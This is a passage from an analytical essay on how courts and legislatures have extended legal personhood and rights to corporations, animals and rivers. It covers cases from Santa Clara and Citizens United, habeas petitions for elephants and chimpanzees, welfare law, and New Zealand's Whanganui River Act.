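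The Court never ruled on Conkling's case. In May 1886 it decided another of the railroad's cases, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, in which Conkling was not among the lawyers. The justices ruled for the railroad because the state's valuation included fences that the state had no authority to assess. They said this made it unnecessary to decide the constitutional question.

In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company*, the U.S. Supreme Court's reporter of decisions, Bancroft Davis, added a headnote that described corporations as "persons within the intent of the clause" on equal protection. A headnote is a summary that appears above an opinion and has no legal force. Winkler (2018) says in *The Untold Story of the Corporate Rights Movement* that the headnote was wrong, but that within a few years courts around the country, including the Supreme Court, were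 citing the case for that claim. Harkins adds that Davis knew the claim was false.

This is a little unfair to Davis. Before the argument, Chief Justice Morrison Waite had told the lawyers that the justices did not want to hear about this point because they all thought the amendment covered these corporations. Davis asked Waite whether to mention the remark, and Waite let him decide. *Karlan's Court*, a column by the law professor Pamela Karlan, treats the case as evidence of how sure the justices were. Davis seems to have correctly reported the justices' belief but mistakenly presented it as their decision.

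The more lasting problem is that nobody had to explain why corporations were persons. Justice Stephen Field, whom Harkins calls a devoted friend of the railroads, wrote the next few opinions that treated them as persons. The companies lost each of those cases on other grounds, so Field never had to justify that treatment to the full Court. Earlier, as a judge in a lower court, he had justified it with the aggregate theory, arguing that anyone who takes a company's property takes it from the shareholders.

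### Speech and religion

Citizens United, a conservative non-profit corporation, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. A federal law barred corporations and unions from paying for such broadcasts shortly before an election. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government may not restrict independent political spending just because the spender is a corporation. Corporations still may not give money directly to federal candidates.

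As Harkins explains, the majority asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment protects, whoever the speaker was. On that approach, the right rests partly on the interests of listeners, as the journalist's right to protect sources does in Raz's example. The majority largely avoided the question of what a corporation is, but when the justices described corporations, they mostly used the aggregate theory. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a person's right to speak includes the right to speak together with others. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens returned to Marshall's idea of the corporation as an artificial being and argued that corporations' wealth gave them too much power over elections.

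The First Amendment binds the states only through the Fourteenth, which protects "persons", so a corporation that challenges a state law on free speech grounds must also count as a person under the Fourteenth. The Court has cited *Santa Clara* to hold that corporations do, for example in 1978, when it struck down a Massachusetts ban on corporate spending in referendums.

*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014) concerned federal rules that required employers' health plans to cover contraceptives. The Christian family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected to some of the contraceptives on religious grounds. The issue had badly divided the lower courts. Harkins counts eight separate opinions from eleven appeals judges in this case and a nearly identical one.

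The Supreme Court ruled for the company, again by five to four. It relied on a 1993 statute that protects a "person's exercise of religion", and did not decide the constitutional claim. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the law treats corporations as persons to protect the people connected with them, in this case the owners. This was the aggregate theory again, though the thousands of employees who would lose coverage were also connected with the company. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that people who incorporate a business separate themselves from its debts, and asked why the separation should hold only when it suits them. Dewey had made much the same complaint in 1926, writing that the corporation had to a considerable extent "had it both ways".

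### Montana and Hawaii try to take a power back

In 2026 two states revived the grant theory to get around *Citizens United*. Hawaii's Act 11, which the governor signed in May, declares that the powers the state grants to corporations and similar bodies do not include spending money to influence elections. On 3 November, Montana's voters approved a similar measure, Initiative 194, by 65 percent to 34. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court intervenes (Mabie 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). Hawaii's law is due to take effect in July 2027.

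Montana had banned corporate spending on elections once before, in 1912, when voters were angry at a copper company's political power. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 2012 because it conflicted with *Citizens United*. *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that the new measure is meant to work differently, by leaving election spending out of the powers that Montana gives to "artificial persons". An organisation that spends anyway loses its state privileges, including the limited liability that protects owners from its debts. Individuals, political action committees and news coverage are exempt.

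Tom Moore, who devised the legal theory, told Osmonbekov that no court has held that a state must give corporations this power. "It's not regulation; it's redefinition," he said. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, replied that a state can't make corporations give up constitutional protections in return for the benefits of incorporation.

Smith seems more likely to win. The majority in *Citizens United* had already rejected the argument that a state may require corporations to stay silent in exchange for those benefits. Both laws also cover companies from other states, and Montana can hardly claim to be redefining a company that Delaware created. Moore's best answer is that the Court has never ruled on a law that withholds a power instead of forbidding its use. Dewey thought the theories could not settle questions like whether that difference is real.

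The Montana Republican Party and several non-profit corporations sued on election day to overturn the state's initiative. The party is not a corporation, but it benefits from corporate spending (Winger, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*, 2026). Montana's attorney general has declined to defend the measure (Ambarian, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*, 2026). Hawaii faces two suits over Act 11. One is from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business group, which calls the law a sweeping ban on political speech (*U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights*, 2026). By mid-November the judge had ruled on neither suit, according to a page from a group that supports the law (Wing, *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, 2026).

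### Legal logic or money?

A judge who reasons by analogy starts from a settled case and asks whether the new case is similar in the ways that mattered. A series of small steps like this can extend a right a long way, even if the judges who accept them don't care about business. If the state may not unfairly take a farmer's land, it may not unfairly take a railroad's track, because people own the track too. Most newspapers are companies, and in 1936 the Supreme Court held that a newspaper company could claim freedom of the press. In 1978 a bank persuaded the Court that other companies could speak about referendums, and in 2010 the Court extended this to elections for office.

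When judges decide a corporation's rights by analogy, the result depends on which comparison they choose. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that a corporation has no right against self-incrimination, because the state created it and may inspect it. In the same opinion, the Court held that corporations have some protection against unreasonable searches, because a corporation is only an association of individuals. Both conclusions may be sensible, but neither theory supports both.

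Litigants with money have more influence over which comparisons judges hear. Southern Pacific could refuse to pay taxes in several counties, hire former senators and wait for a suitable case. Field warned in 1886 that the question would keep coming back until the Court decided it. The railroads, unlike a freed farmworker in Georgia, could afford to keep bringing it. Winkler's count therefore partly reflects who was able to sue.

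Judges' own beliefs mattered as well as the quality of the case in front of them. In 1892 a committee of Black citizens in New Orleans planned a test case against segregated trains about as carefully as any railroad would have, with an able lawyer and a passenger, Homer Plessy, chosen for the purpose. They lost seven to one in 1896. The Los Angeles Review of Books reports that corporations won most of their cases in the period and African Americans lost most of theirs, although the companies lost the early cases in which Field called them persons.

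The five tests are less conclusive here than for the vote. The timing points to interest, since the railroads made their argument when California raised their taxes. The cost test hardly applies, because the counties lost the revenue, not the judges who granted the right. Companies applied pressure through their ability to sue again and did not threaten revolt.

No theory of the word "person" can explain why the Fourteenth Amendment protected railroads from unequal taxes but not Homer Plessy from segregation, when Congress had written it for Black Americans like him. But the justices did not side only with the rich. On the day they decided *Santa Clara*, they also ruled unanimously for a Chinese laundry owner, because San Francisco had refused permits to about 200 Chinese applicants while granting them to nearly everyone else. Lawyers for Californian corporations had also brought cases for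 Chinese immigrants, and federal judges drew on both sets of cases to build a broad reading of "person". Corporations have never won the vote, so legal doctrine clearly limited what money could get them.

Corporate rights have lasted for well over a century, but this is weak evidence that they rest on principle, because companies still have the money to defend them. Money seems to explain why the courts heard so many corporate cases, and legal reasoning explains fairly well which claims succeeded. The judges' views on race explain the contrast with Plessy v. Ferguson.

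### Rights that pass through

The case for corporate rights has the same form as the consistency argument for giving women the vote. Both extend a right to new holders because they share the feature that justifies it for existing ones. For property, that feature is that somebody would suffer if the state took it. When a company owns the property, the people who would suffer are its shareholders, so the argument can be sound even if the company itself doesn't matter morally.

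Judges extended rights to companies by analogy without asking whether companies have moral status, and they did so in the same decades in which they were failing people whose moral status should have been obvious. Extending a right by analogy is therefore not evidence that judges recognized moral status in the recipient.

It also matters whether the right gives members anything they lack as individuals. In 1958 the Supreme Court allowed the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that was legally a corporation, to withhold its membership list from the state of Alabama. The members needed the organisation to claim this right for them, because going to court to protect their own anonymity would have revealed who they were. By contrast, a pensioner whose fund holds shares in a large retailer can already spend her own money on elections, and when the managers spend the company's money, she may be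 helping to pay for a candidate she voted against.

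## Animals in court and in welfare law

In most of the world the law treats elephants as property, although they can suffer, remember and grieve, while a company can hold rights even though it's hard to see how anyone could wrong it. Animals can't vote, strike or pay for test cases. If arguments from consistency can extend rights without any help from power, they should be able to extend them to animals.

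Most of the court cases rely on habeas corpus, the old procedure by which a court orders whoever is holding a prisoner to justify it. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American charity, has filed such petitions for chimpanzees and elephants in several states. It asks for one right, to bodily liberty, and for the animals' transfer to sanctuaries. These are the main cases, including two that other people brought in South America:

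| Date | Court | Animals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Trial court in Mendoza, Argentina | Cecilia, a chimpanzee | Granted |
| January 2022 | Constitutional Court of Ecuador | Estrellita, a woolly monkey | Rights recognised after her death |
| June 2022 | New York Court of Appeals | Happy, an elephant | Refused, 5–2 |
| January 2025 | Colorado Supreme Court | Five elephants | Refused |
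| July 2026 | Michigan Supreme Court | Seven chimpanzees | Appeal not heard |
| November 2026 | Hawaii Supreme Court | Mari and Vaigai, elephants | Argued, no decision by mid-month |

### The argument from limited capacities

The best-known philosophical argument for animal rights starts from human beings who lack the abilities that people usually cite when they deny rights to animals:

1. A human infant has a right not to be caged for other people's entertainment.
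2. An infant cannot reason, make agreements or carry out duties, so a being can have this right without those abilities.
3. Some animals equal or exceed some human beings in every ability that might matter to this right, such as feeling pain, remembering and wanting company.
4. Species alone is not a relevant difference.
5. So those animals should have the right too.

Defenders of the argument also cite adults with profound and permanent cognitive disabilities, since one could object that an infant has rights because of what she will become. These adults will never reason or carry out duties, yet nobody may put them in a cage. Philosophers often call this the argument from marginal cases, though many of them dislike the name because it suggests that disabled people are only marginally human.

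The claim about animals' abilities is fairly well supported for elephants and chimpanzees. In the New York case, experts described elephants' self-awareness, long-term memory and empathy, and hardly anyone disputed their testimony. Justice Elizabeth Welch, who dissented in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), retold a researcher's story about Bruno, a laboratory chimpanzee who had learned some sign language. When the researcher asked for his name, Bruno signed "key out". Scientists disagree about how much apes mean by their signs, but the case for chimpanzees' intelligence doesn't depend on this story.

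The argument also supports more than the Nonhuman Rights Project asks for. The project's lawyers stress autonomy, and one of them said in Civil Beat's *Should Animals Have Human Rights* (2026) that they are focusing on great apes, elephants and perhaps later dolphins and whales. But infants aren't autonomous, and if an infant has the right because she can suffer and has a life that can go well or badly, then a hen seems to qualify too.

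### Belonging to the human kind

Chief Judge DiFiore wrote for the New York majority in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny* that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". On this view, an elephant's intelligence is irrelevant because habeas protection for humans doesn't depend on their intelligence.

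That describes the law without justifying it. The philosopher Carl Cohen tried to justify it in a 1986 article defending experiments on animals. He argued that rights belong to beings of a kind that is normally capable of moral judgement, and that a human being who lacks this capacity because of a disability still belongs to that kind.

It is hard to explain why an individual's rights should depend on what other members of her species can do. If rights depend on what is normal for the species, an elephant who learned to reason as well as any judge would have none, because other elephants can't. Women who wanted to vote had objected to much the same reasoning when men told them that women in general had no aptitude for politics.

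A defender can reply that a being qualifies for rights either by belonging to a rational kind or by being rational itself. This would give rights to the clever elephant and every human being, but not to ordinary elephants. The reply is consistent, but the defender still hasn't explained why an infant should get rights from other people's abilities.

Some people argue from loyalty that we owe more to other humans than to animals, as parents owe more to their own children. That may be true, but loyalty to humans would not by itself justify confining animals, just as a father's right to feed his own daughter first does not allow him to lock up a neighbour's child.

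A better argument for using species as the boundary for rights is practical. If judges started to ask which animals were intelligent enough to have a right to liberty, somebody might ask the same of disabled people. A rule that covers every human being prevents this, but a legislature could keep that rule and add elephants to it. The concern about disabled people therefore doesn't justify excluding other animals, although it is a reason to protect all humans.

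### Rights in return for duties

The other main reply is that rights come with duties, which animals cannot carry out. Judge Ackerman relied on this argument in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2025), writing for the Michigan Court of Appeals when it refused habeas corpus to seven chimpanzees in a roadside zoo. He cited William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century authority on English law, who wrote that people give up part of their natural liberty in return for the benefits of society. He also quoted Thomas Hobbes, who thought people could not make covenants with animals because animals don't understand speech.

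Welch answered with the argument from limited capacities. If only those who can knowingly accept the law's obligations count as persons, then people who cannot do so because of age or infirmity are not persons either, and nobody could use habeas corpus to free them. She drew on a brief by Peter Singer and two colleagues, who argued that no classical theorist of the social contract derived basic rights from the ability to bear duties. Locke, for example, thought people had natural rights before government existed. They added that Hobbes saw that his reasoning excluded many humans. In *Leviathan* he grouped children and the mad with beasts as beings to whom law does not apply.

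DiFiore had tried to avoid this problem by saying that animals cannot bear duties "neither individually nor collectively". The distinction depends on the word "collectively", since some individual humans can't bear duties either. The reply from duties therefore becomes the reply from kind, with the same difficulty. A contract theorist could say instead that we protect infants because we were all infants once, and protect people with dementia because we may get it. Neither reason covers someone born with a profound disability, whose condition no adult who makes the rules will ever share.

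The law already protects infants without demanding anything in return, as Kurki's bundle account shows. DiFiore's comparison with companies is stronger. She wrote that corporations bear legal duties and are constructs through which human beings act. The second point is the aggregate theory, which derives a corporation's rights from the people behind it and so gives no basis for an elephant's rights.

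### Slavery, slippery slopes and sanctuaries

Judge Rowan Wilson, one of the two New York dissenters, thought it irrelevant whether an elephant is a person. He noted that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people when the law still classed them as property. He argued that courts should ask whether a particular confinement is unjust, weighing its harm to the animal against its value to everyone else. He opened his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo whom the Bronx Zoo, later Happy's home, displayed in its monkey house in 1906. Judge Jenny Rivera wrote in a separate dissent that Happy's captivity was "an affront to a civilized society", according to E&E News.

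The majority called the comparison with slaves, women and children "odious". Ackerman gave a more useful answer. He called the episodes of slavery "failures to honor human personhood, not expansions of it", because the law had treated persons as property. Decisions against slavery therefore corrected the law's treatment of people who had been persons all along. This is true, and it distinguishes them from elephants, though it is much easier to see now than when slave owners' lawyers were arguing about it. Wilson's argument needed only the legal point that being property doesn't rule out habeas corpus, so it didn't depend on elephants being like slaves.

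DiFiore also worried about where the reasoning would stop. If elephants qualify, she asked, what about dogs, cows, pigs and chickens, which are routinely kept in far tighter confinement than Happy? She predicted "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", including disruption to farming, medical research and pet ownership. Ackerman likewise found "no natural stopping point" to an exception for intelligent animals.

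John Adams raised the same objection in 1776, when he warned that votes for poor men would lead to votes for women. He was right about where the argument for extending the vote led, and DiFiore may be right about where this one leads. But the fact that a principle covers pigs as well as elephants is a reason to reject it only for someone already sure that what we do to pigs is acceptable. Her worry is more reasonable as a point about courts. A judge who freed Happy could not hold hearings on the future of agriculture, and would leave many farmers unsure whether their farms were lawful.

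Several courts also objected that the animals would not go free, because a sanctuary is another enclosure. The Colorado court treated a transfer between two forms of confinement as a further reason to refuse the writ. This objection looks weaker beside the Michigan statute that Ackerman cites, which defines a "prisoner" to include a child whose custody is in dispute. In a custody case, the court hands the child to a better guardian, which is roughly what the Nonhuman Rights Project wanted for Happy. New York precedents require immediate release more strictly, so the objection had more force there.

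### Michigan and Hawaii in 2026

In its order of 17 July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court left Ackerman's decision in force without ruling on whether chimpanzees have rights. The majority wrote only that they were "not persuaded" to review the questions. Welch would have heard the case to consider whether the common law should change with the science, though she didn't hold that chimpanzees have rights. She doubted that Blackstone's reading of Genesis was a sound basis for modern law. She also cited Singer's *The Expanding Circle*, so at least one judge is aware of the philosophical argument for consistency. In August the Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to reconsider (*Motion for Reconsideration*, 2026).

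Hawaii's appeals court ruled in January 2026 that the state's habeas statute does not cover Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who have lived together at the Honolulu Zoo for 34 years and share about an acre and a half. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, Judge Hiraoka (2026) wrote that the statute applies to "persons" and that the ordinary meaning of the word excludes animals. He cited a 1980 theft case in which the court held that a dolphin was not "any other person" whom the defendant could claim to have been protecting. His two colleagues sympathised with the elephants but told the elephants' lawyers to ask the legislature.

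Hawaiʻi's supreme court agreed in June to hear the case. On 9 November, the justices heard arguments in a school theatre in front of about 500 pupils (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity*). The charity's lawyer asked only for a hearing on whether the elephants could go free. The court had not ruled when Ladao (2026) reported on the case a few days later in *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*.

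In January 2026, a Pennsylvania judge went slightly further than these courts by issuing a habeas order in the Nonhuman Rights Project's suit over the Pittsburgh Zoo's elephants, according to the group's *History made* (2026). A hearing was to follow on the zoo's motion to dismiss. Such an order starts an inquiry into the confinement but doesn't mean the animals have won.

### Cecilia and Estrellita

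Cecilia, a chimpanzee, lived alone in a concrete enclosure at the zoo in Mendoza, Argentina, after her companions died. In 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted a habeas corpus petition for her, declared her a non-human subject of rights, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where Cecilia arrived the next year. Mauricio relied partly on the constitutional right to a healthy environment. She wrote that she was giving Cecilia the rights suited to a chimpanzee rather than human rights, and that these included the right to live in an environment appropriate to her species.

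Granting an animal one right need not lead to granting it every right. Under the interest theory, a being's rights can depend on what is good for it, and a chimpanzee would not benefit from being able to vote.

A woman in Ecuador kept a woolly monkey named Estrellita at home for 18 years. In 2019 officials seized Estrellita because keeping her was illegal, and she died in a zoo within weeks. The woman had petitioned for her return, and Ecuador's Constitutional Court later held that individual wild animals have rights under the part of the constitution that protects nature. It found that people had violated Estrellita's rights twice, first by taking her from the forest and then by seizing her without considering what she needed after so long with humans. The court also accepted that people may go on eating animals.

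The South American judges could draw on constitutional provisions on the environment, whereas DiFiore had centuries of cases about human prisoners. The South American judges' philosophical reasoning was not obviously better than that of the American judges. Both South American rulings were also easy to obey, because Mendoza had to give up only one chimpanzee and Estrellita had already died.

### What welfare laws regulate

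Legislatures have protected animals for much longer than lawyers have sought habeas corpus for them. In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to cruelly beat or ill-treat cattle, sheep and horses. Two years later the abolitionists Wilberforce and Buxton helped found a society to enforce the Act. New York now punishes torture, neglect and abandonment, and requires vets to report suspected cruelty. Its courts may consider a pet's best interests in a divorce. DiFiore cited these laws as proof that animals are not mere "things".

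Animals are still property. A welfare law puts duties on the owner, and may regulate how a farmer kills a pig, but it normally leaves him free to keep, sell and kill the animal. The pig has no standing, so she can't sue if officials do nothing. Kurki would say that she has a few modest rights, but she has no protection against being owned.

Lawyers for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, objected in their petition to her captivity itself. They did not dispute that the zoo complied with every law on elephant care, so a welfare inspector could have done nothing for her. She was never released, and Civil Beat reports that vets put her down in 2026, when she was 55.

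The growth of welfare law is a poor guide to how many animals live well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and that by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. It puts the number of chickens killed at about 200 million a day.

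These totals do not show that people care less about animals than they did in 1900, because there are now far more people, they are richer, and many have switched from beef to chicken. Replacing the meat from one steer means killing well over a hundred chickens. But the number of animals suffering may have risen enormously even as their written legal protections improved.

Welfare laws can be worth having even when they grant no rights. The European Union's ban on bare battery cages, which took full effect in 2012, changed the lives of hundreds of millions of hens, whereas a complete victory for the elephants Mari and Vaigai would move only the two of them.

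### Groups that cannot speak for themselves

Forethought's essay uses farmed animals to question whether past moral progress gives us reason to expect more. Even if that progress was real and had a reliable cause, the essay argues, the cause was in many cases the excluded group's own campaigning, through persuasion, protest and strikes. Chickens cannot do any of these things, so the process that helped earlier groups could keep working and still never help them.

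A group can gain legal protection without campaigning for it. Infants never have, and the law protects them more strictly than almost any other group. They do have parents, though, and every legislator was once a child. Children have also had allies who stood to gain from protecting them. In 1833 the British Parliament banned children under nine from working in most textile mills, after a campaign in which adult workers took a large part. The mills could not easily run without children, so the adults hoped that limits on children's hours would shorten their own.

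Prisoners pose the opposite problem for the account. They can speak, sue and riot, but this often gets them very little when most voters dislike them and politicians gain nothing by agreeing. In 2005 a British prisoner, John Hirst, persuaded the European Court of Human Rights that a voting ban on all convicted prisoners was too sweeping. In 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. The government eventually settled the matter by letting a small number of prisoners vote while on temporary release.

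Animals lack the advantages that infants have, and unlike prisoners, they cannot speak for themselves. Some resist, but attacking a keeper wins an elephant no concessions. When Daisy, Honolulu's first elephant, killed her handler in 1933, the authorities put her down. Animals have still gained from human campaigns. SeaWorld stopped breeding orcas after the 2013 documentary *Blackfish*, and the Ringling circus retired its elephants from performing in 2016. According to Civil Beat, two laboratory chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, lost in court in New York, but public pressure later got them into a sanctuary.

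Forethought's argument therefore holds in a narrower form. A group that cannot speak for itself can still gain protection, but that depends on whether others notice it, like it and can afford to help. Chickens do badly on all three counts.

### The five tests for animals

The timing gives some support to the view that argument drove these changes. SeaWorld and the circus changed course after campaigns had shown the public how the animals lived, and the court cases rest on research into animal minds done since Blackstone's time. But both companies sell tickets, so they may have been responding to a change in their customers' attitudes. When Hawaii restricted the import of exotic animals for circuses in 2018, the governor said the main reason was human safety.

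The interests opposed to extending rights to animals are unusually easy to identify. Farming, zoo and biomedical research groups filed briefs in Happy's case. In Hawaii, the Hawaii Veterinary Medical Association and American Veterinary Medical Association's *Motion for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) sought to support the zoo. DiFiore named the cost to owners as a reason for refusing, which judges deciding who counts as a person rarely do so openly. Her statement doesn't prove that cost decided the case, because precedent also supported her decision, but no court has yet granted animals a right that would cost an industry much.

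The animals themselves exerted no pressure, and their human allies had customers' money and votes to use but nothing like a general strike.

The clearest evidence that human interests shape animal welfare law is its selective coverage. The federal Animal Welfare Act of 1966 covers zoos and many laboratories but not farm animals raised for food. Hawaii's law against cruel confinement in a cage protects a "pet animal". New York bans elephants from entertainment but exempts accredited zoos. A pig suffers in a narrow crate whether or not anyone intends to eat her, so these distinctions reflect the animals' value to people rather than any principle about suffering.

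Britain has kept and widened its animal cruelty laws for two centuries, even though animals cannot defend the laws that protect them. This is good evidence that people really think cruelty is wrong, at least where avoiding it requires little sacrifice.

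## Rivers and ecosystems as legal persons

In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans, rivers and the natural environment as a whole. People could still cut down trees under his proposal, he explained, just as the state can execute people even though they have rights.

Stone's complaint about existing law was practical. If a factory pollutes a stream, only people who own land along it can sue. They may not bother, because they pollute the stream too or depend on the factory for work or business. If they do sue, the court counts only their losses. In Stone's example, the pollution does $10,000 of damage a year to the stream but costs the landowners only $3,000. If cleaning up would cost the factory more than $3,000, it will pay the landowners and go on polluting, and nobody has to spend the money on the stream.

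Stone held that a thing has legal rights only if it can bring a case in its own name, the court considers the injury to the thing itself, and the remedy benefits it. He compared two societies that both allow slavery. In one, a master can sue a man who beats his slave and collect the slave's lost market value. In the other, the slave can sue and collect damages for his own pain. Both laws discourage beatings, but only the second gives the slave a right.

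Under Stone's plan, an environmental group that thought a river was in danger would ask a court to appoint it the river's guardian, much as courts appoint guardians for adults who can't manage their own affairs. The guardian could inspect the river, sue polluters and use the damages to dredge it and restock it with fish. Stone accepted that full restoration would sometimes cost too much. He imagined a power station that saves a million homes $1 a year each but threatens a rare sea urchin, and suggested that the station's owners might establish a colony of urchins somewhere else.

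### "A bit unthinkable"

Stone expected people to laugh at his proposal. He wrote that every extension of rights to something new had been "a bit unthinkable" beforehand. In 1875, for example, Wisconsin's highest court refused to let a woman practise law because nature had supposedly designed women for homes and children. Stone also thought the problem was circular, because people resist giving a thing rights until they value it for itself, but find it hard to value it for itself until it has rights.

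This is a good reason not to treat ridicule as an argument, but it does little to support rights for rivers, because many proposals that sounded absurd were absurd, and we mostly remember the ones that were adopted.

The argument that animals deserve rights because of the capacities they share with infants doesn't help rivers either. An elephant can feel pain and remember, but a river has no experiences, even if the fish in it do. Stone's best appeal to consistency compared rivers to companies. He answered the objection that streams cannot speak by pointing out that companies can't either, and that lawyers speak for them. This shows that a river could be a legal person, but not that it should be one, since a company's rights protect the people behind it. Some environmental philosophers think that ecosystems matter for their own sake, but that is a new premise, which most legislators had never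 accepted.

Davis Keeler, a lawyer, answered Stone in a Reason magazine article also titled *Should Trees Have Standing?* He concluded that Stone was really defending "the interests of certain individuals." Stone had partly conceded this when he wrote that one could see the guardian as acting for future generations and for people whose losses are too small to sue over, such as a man who sells fishing bait. On this reading, a river's rights work much like a company's, by collecting many human claims under one name. But Stone also wanted courts to count losses that cost no human any money, such as the extinction of a bird with no commercial value.

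### How the Whanganui became a person

The Whanganui River flows from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. Kelly (2020) describes it as the first river in the world to gain legal personhood. For well over a century, the Māori tribes, or *iwi*, who live along the river had been in dispute with the Crown, as New Zealand law calls the government.

In 1840 Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which promised to protect Māori possessions. From the mid-1880s the Crown removed the weirs that Māori on the Whanganui River used to catch eels and lampreys, to let steamboats pass. Courts convicted people who tried to protect the weirs. A 1903 law declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. Later the government diverted the Whanganui's headwaters into the Tongariro hydroelectric scheme without consulting the iwi (tribe).

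Whanganui Māori petitioned Parliament from the nineteenth century. Between 1938 and 1962 they argued over the riverbed in several courts and before a royal commission. English law required them to claim title to the bed, although they regarded the river as a single living whole. Several rulings found that they had held the bed in 1840, but they eventually lost. They then took their case to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the treaty and reported on the river in 1999. The iwi and the Crown signed a settlement in 2014.

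New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* makes the Whanganui River a legal person, with all the rights, duties and liabilities of one. Te Awa Tupua is the Act's name for the river from the mountains to the sea, including its tributaries and "all its physical and metaphysical elements".

Two people speak for the river, in an office called Te Pou Tupua. The iwi nominate one and the government nominates the other, and they appoint both jointly. *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (Finlayson and Albert, 2017) announced the first holders, Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira, on behalf of the Crown and the iwi. The holders must act in the river's interests and follow four values in the Act, one of which is "I am the River and the River is me". A group of up to 17 people writes a strategy for the river. The group includes members from the iwi, local councils, tourism,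 farming and the power company Genesis Energy.

| What the Crown gave | What it kept or left alone |
|---|---|
| Its parts of the riverbed, which nobody may now sell | Private property rights in the river |
| A requirement that many officials "recognise and provide for" the river's status | The officials' discretion over the final decision |
| A possible veto for the guardians over uses of the bed | No veto over uses of the water |
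| An apology, and an admission that it had breached the treaty | Existing permits, including those for the power scheme |

The NZ Herald reported that the settlement also included $80 million in compensation, $30 million for a fund to improve the river's health and $1 million to set up the new arrangements.

The river owns much of its bed but not the water that flows over it. If a company applies to take more water, the authority that grants permits may treat the guardians as an affected party and hear them, but it doesn't need their agreement. The Act acknowledges that the diversion of the headwaters "remains a significant grievance", but it leaves the permits for the diversion in force.

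### A river's right or a people's claim?

The Whanganui River has rights by Stone's three criteria. Its guardians can go to court in its name, officials must consider harm to it, and it has its own money.

Parliament's stated purposes were to record the apology, carry out the agreement and settle the iwi's historical claims. Personhood also avoided a dispute over who owned the river. The iwi had never accepted that it belonged to the Crown, and the Crown did not want to hand over ownership of a river. If the riverbed belonged to the river itself, neither side had to concede it to the other.

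New Zealand has made two other natural features legal persons, the forest of Te Urewera in 2014 and Mount Taranaki in 2025. Both laws also came out of negotiations with Māori over past wrongs. Many of the country's rivers are polluted, but none has been made a legal person because of its pollution. This is strong evidence that the treaty claims were the reason for granting legal personhood.

The iwi could have asked only for money and land, but they wanted the law to reflect their belief that the people and the river are inseparable. Someone who believes this may see no point in asking which of them holds the right, so it would be wrong to treat the river's personhood as a disguise. An old, accepted principle about keeping treaties also played a part, but it concerned people. The idea that a river is a living whole came from the claimants, and the Crown agreed to recognise it.

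### Other routes

More than 30 countries now recognise rights of nature in some form, according to the page introducing CELDF's *State of Rights of Nature Report* (2026). CELDF, the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, is an American campaign group that helps to write such laws, so it has a reason to count generously. A narrower count from the Stockholm Environment Institute is about 40 rivers, lakes and other freshwater systems with legal rights by 2025. These are some of the best-known cases:

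| Place | What prompted it | Who speaks for nature | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamaqua, Pennsylvania, 2006 | A plan to dump waste in an old coal pit | Residents and the borough | A local ban on dumping sewage sludge, which other towns copied |
| Ecuador, 2008 | A new constitution that drew on Indigenous ideas | Anyone | Courts stopped some projects, but mining continued elsewhere |
| River Atrato, Colombia, 2016 | Pollution from mining | The government and river communities | Communities gained a role, with uncertain funding |
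| Ganges and Yamuna, India, 2017 | A lawsuit over damage to the rivers | State officials | The Supreme Court suspended the ruling |
| Mar Menor lagoon, Spain, 2022 | Farm pollution and mass deaths of fish | Anyone, alongside official committees | The law survived a constitutional challenge |

Tamaqua's residents were mainly trying to protect themselves. Whole Community News' *CELDF releases 1st 'State of Rights of Nature Report'* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes a councillor recalling that the town's clusters of cancer cases hadn't mattered to anyone they asked for help. CELDF's lawyers suggested a new kind of ordinance declaring that "natural communities, and ecosystems" were persons for the purpose of enforcing civil rights. CELDF later helped Grant Township, also in Pennsylvania, pass a similar law against a well for fracking waste. CELDF reports that in 2020 the state revoked the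 well's permit, citing the township's law, although the company's lawsuit against the township continues.

Ecuador went much further by writing the rights of nature into its constitution, with CELDF among the advisers. In 2021 its Constitutional Court used them to stop mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest where the state mining company had permits to explore. The judges wrote that "it is the human being who must adequately adapt to natural processes". Verfassungsblog (March 2026), a constitutional law blog, described a case in which the rights of the Jambato, a harlequin toad, had stopped an infrastructure project. Ecuador is unusual in that these rulings cost somebody money, but it has also continued to mine copper from a huge open pit at Tundayme. In *Rights of nature in global perspective*, a comparison of six countries, Arreaga-Vicuña and Blum-Moarry (2026) found persistent gaps in enforcement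 where the rights of nature conflict with mining and similar industries.

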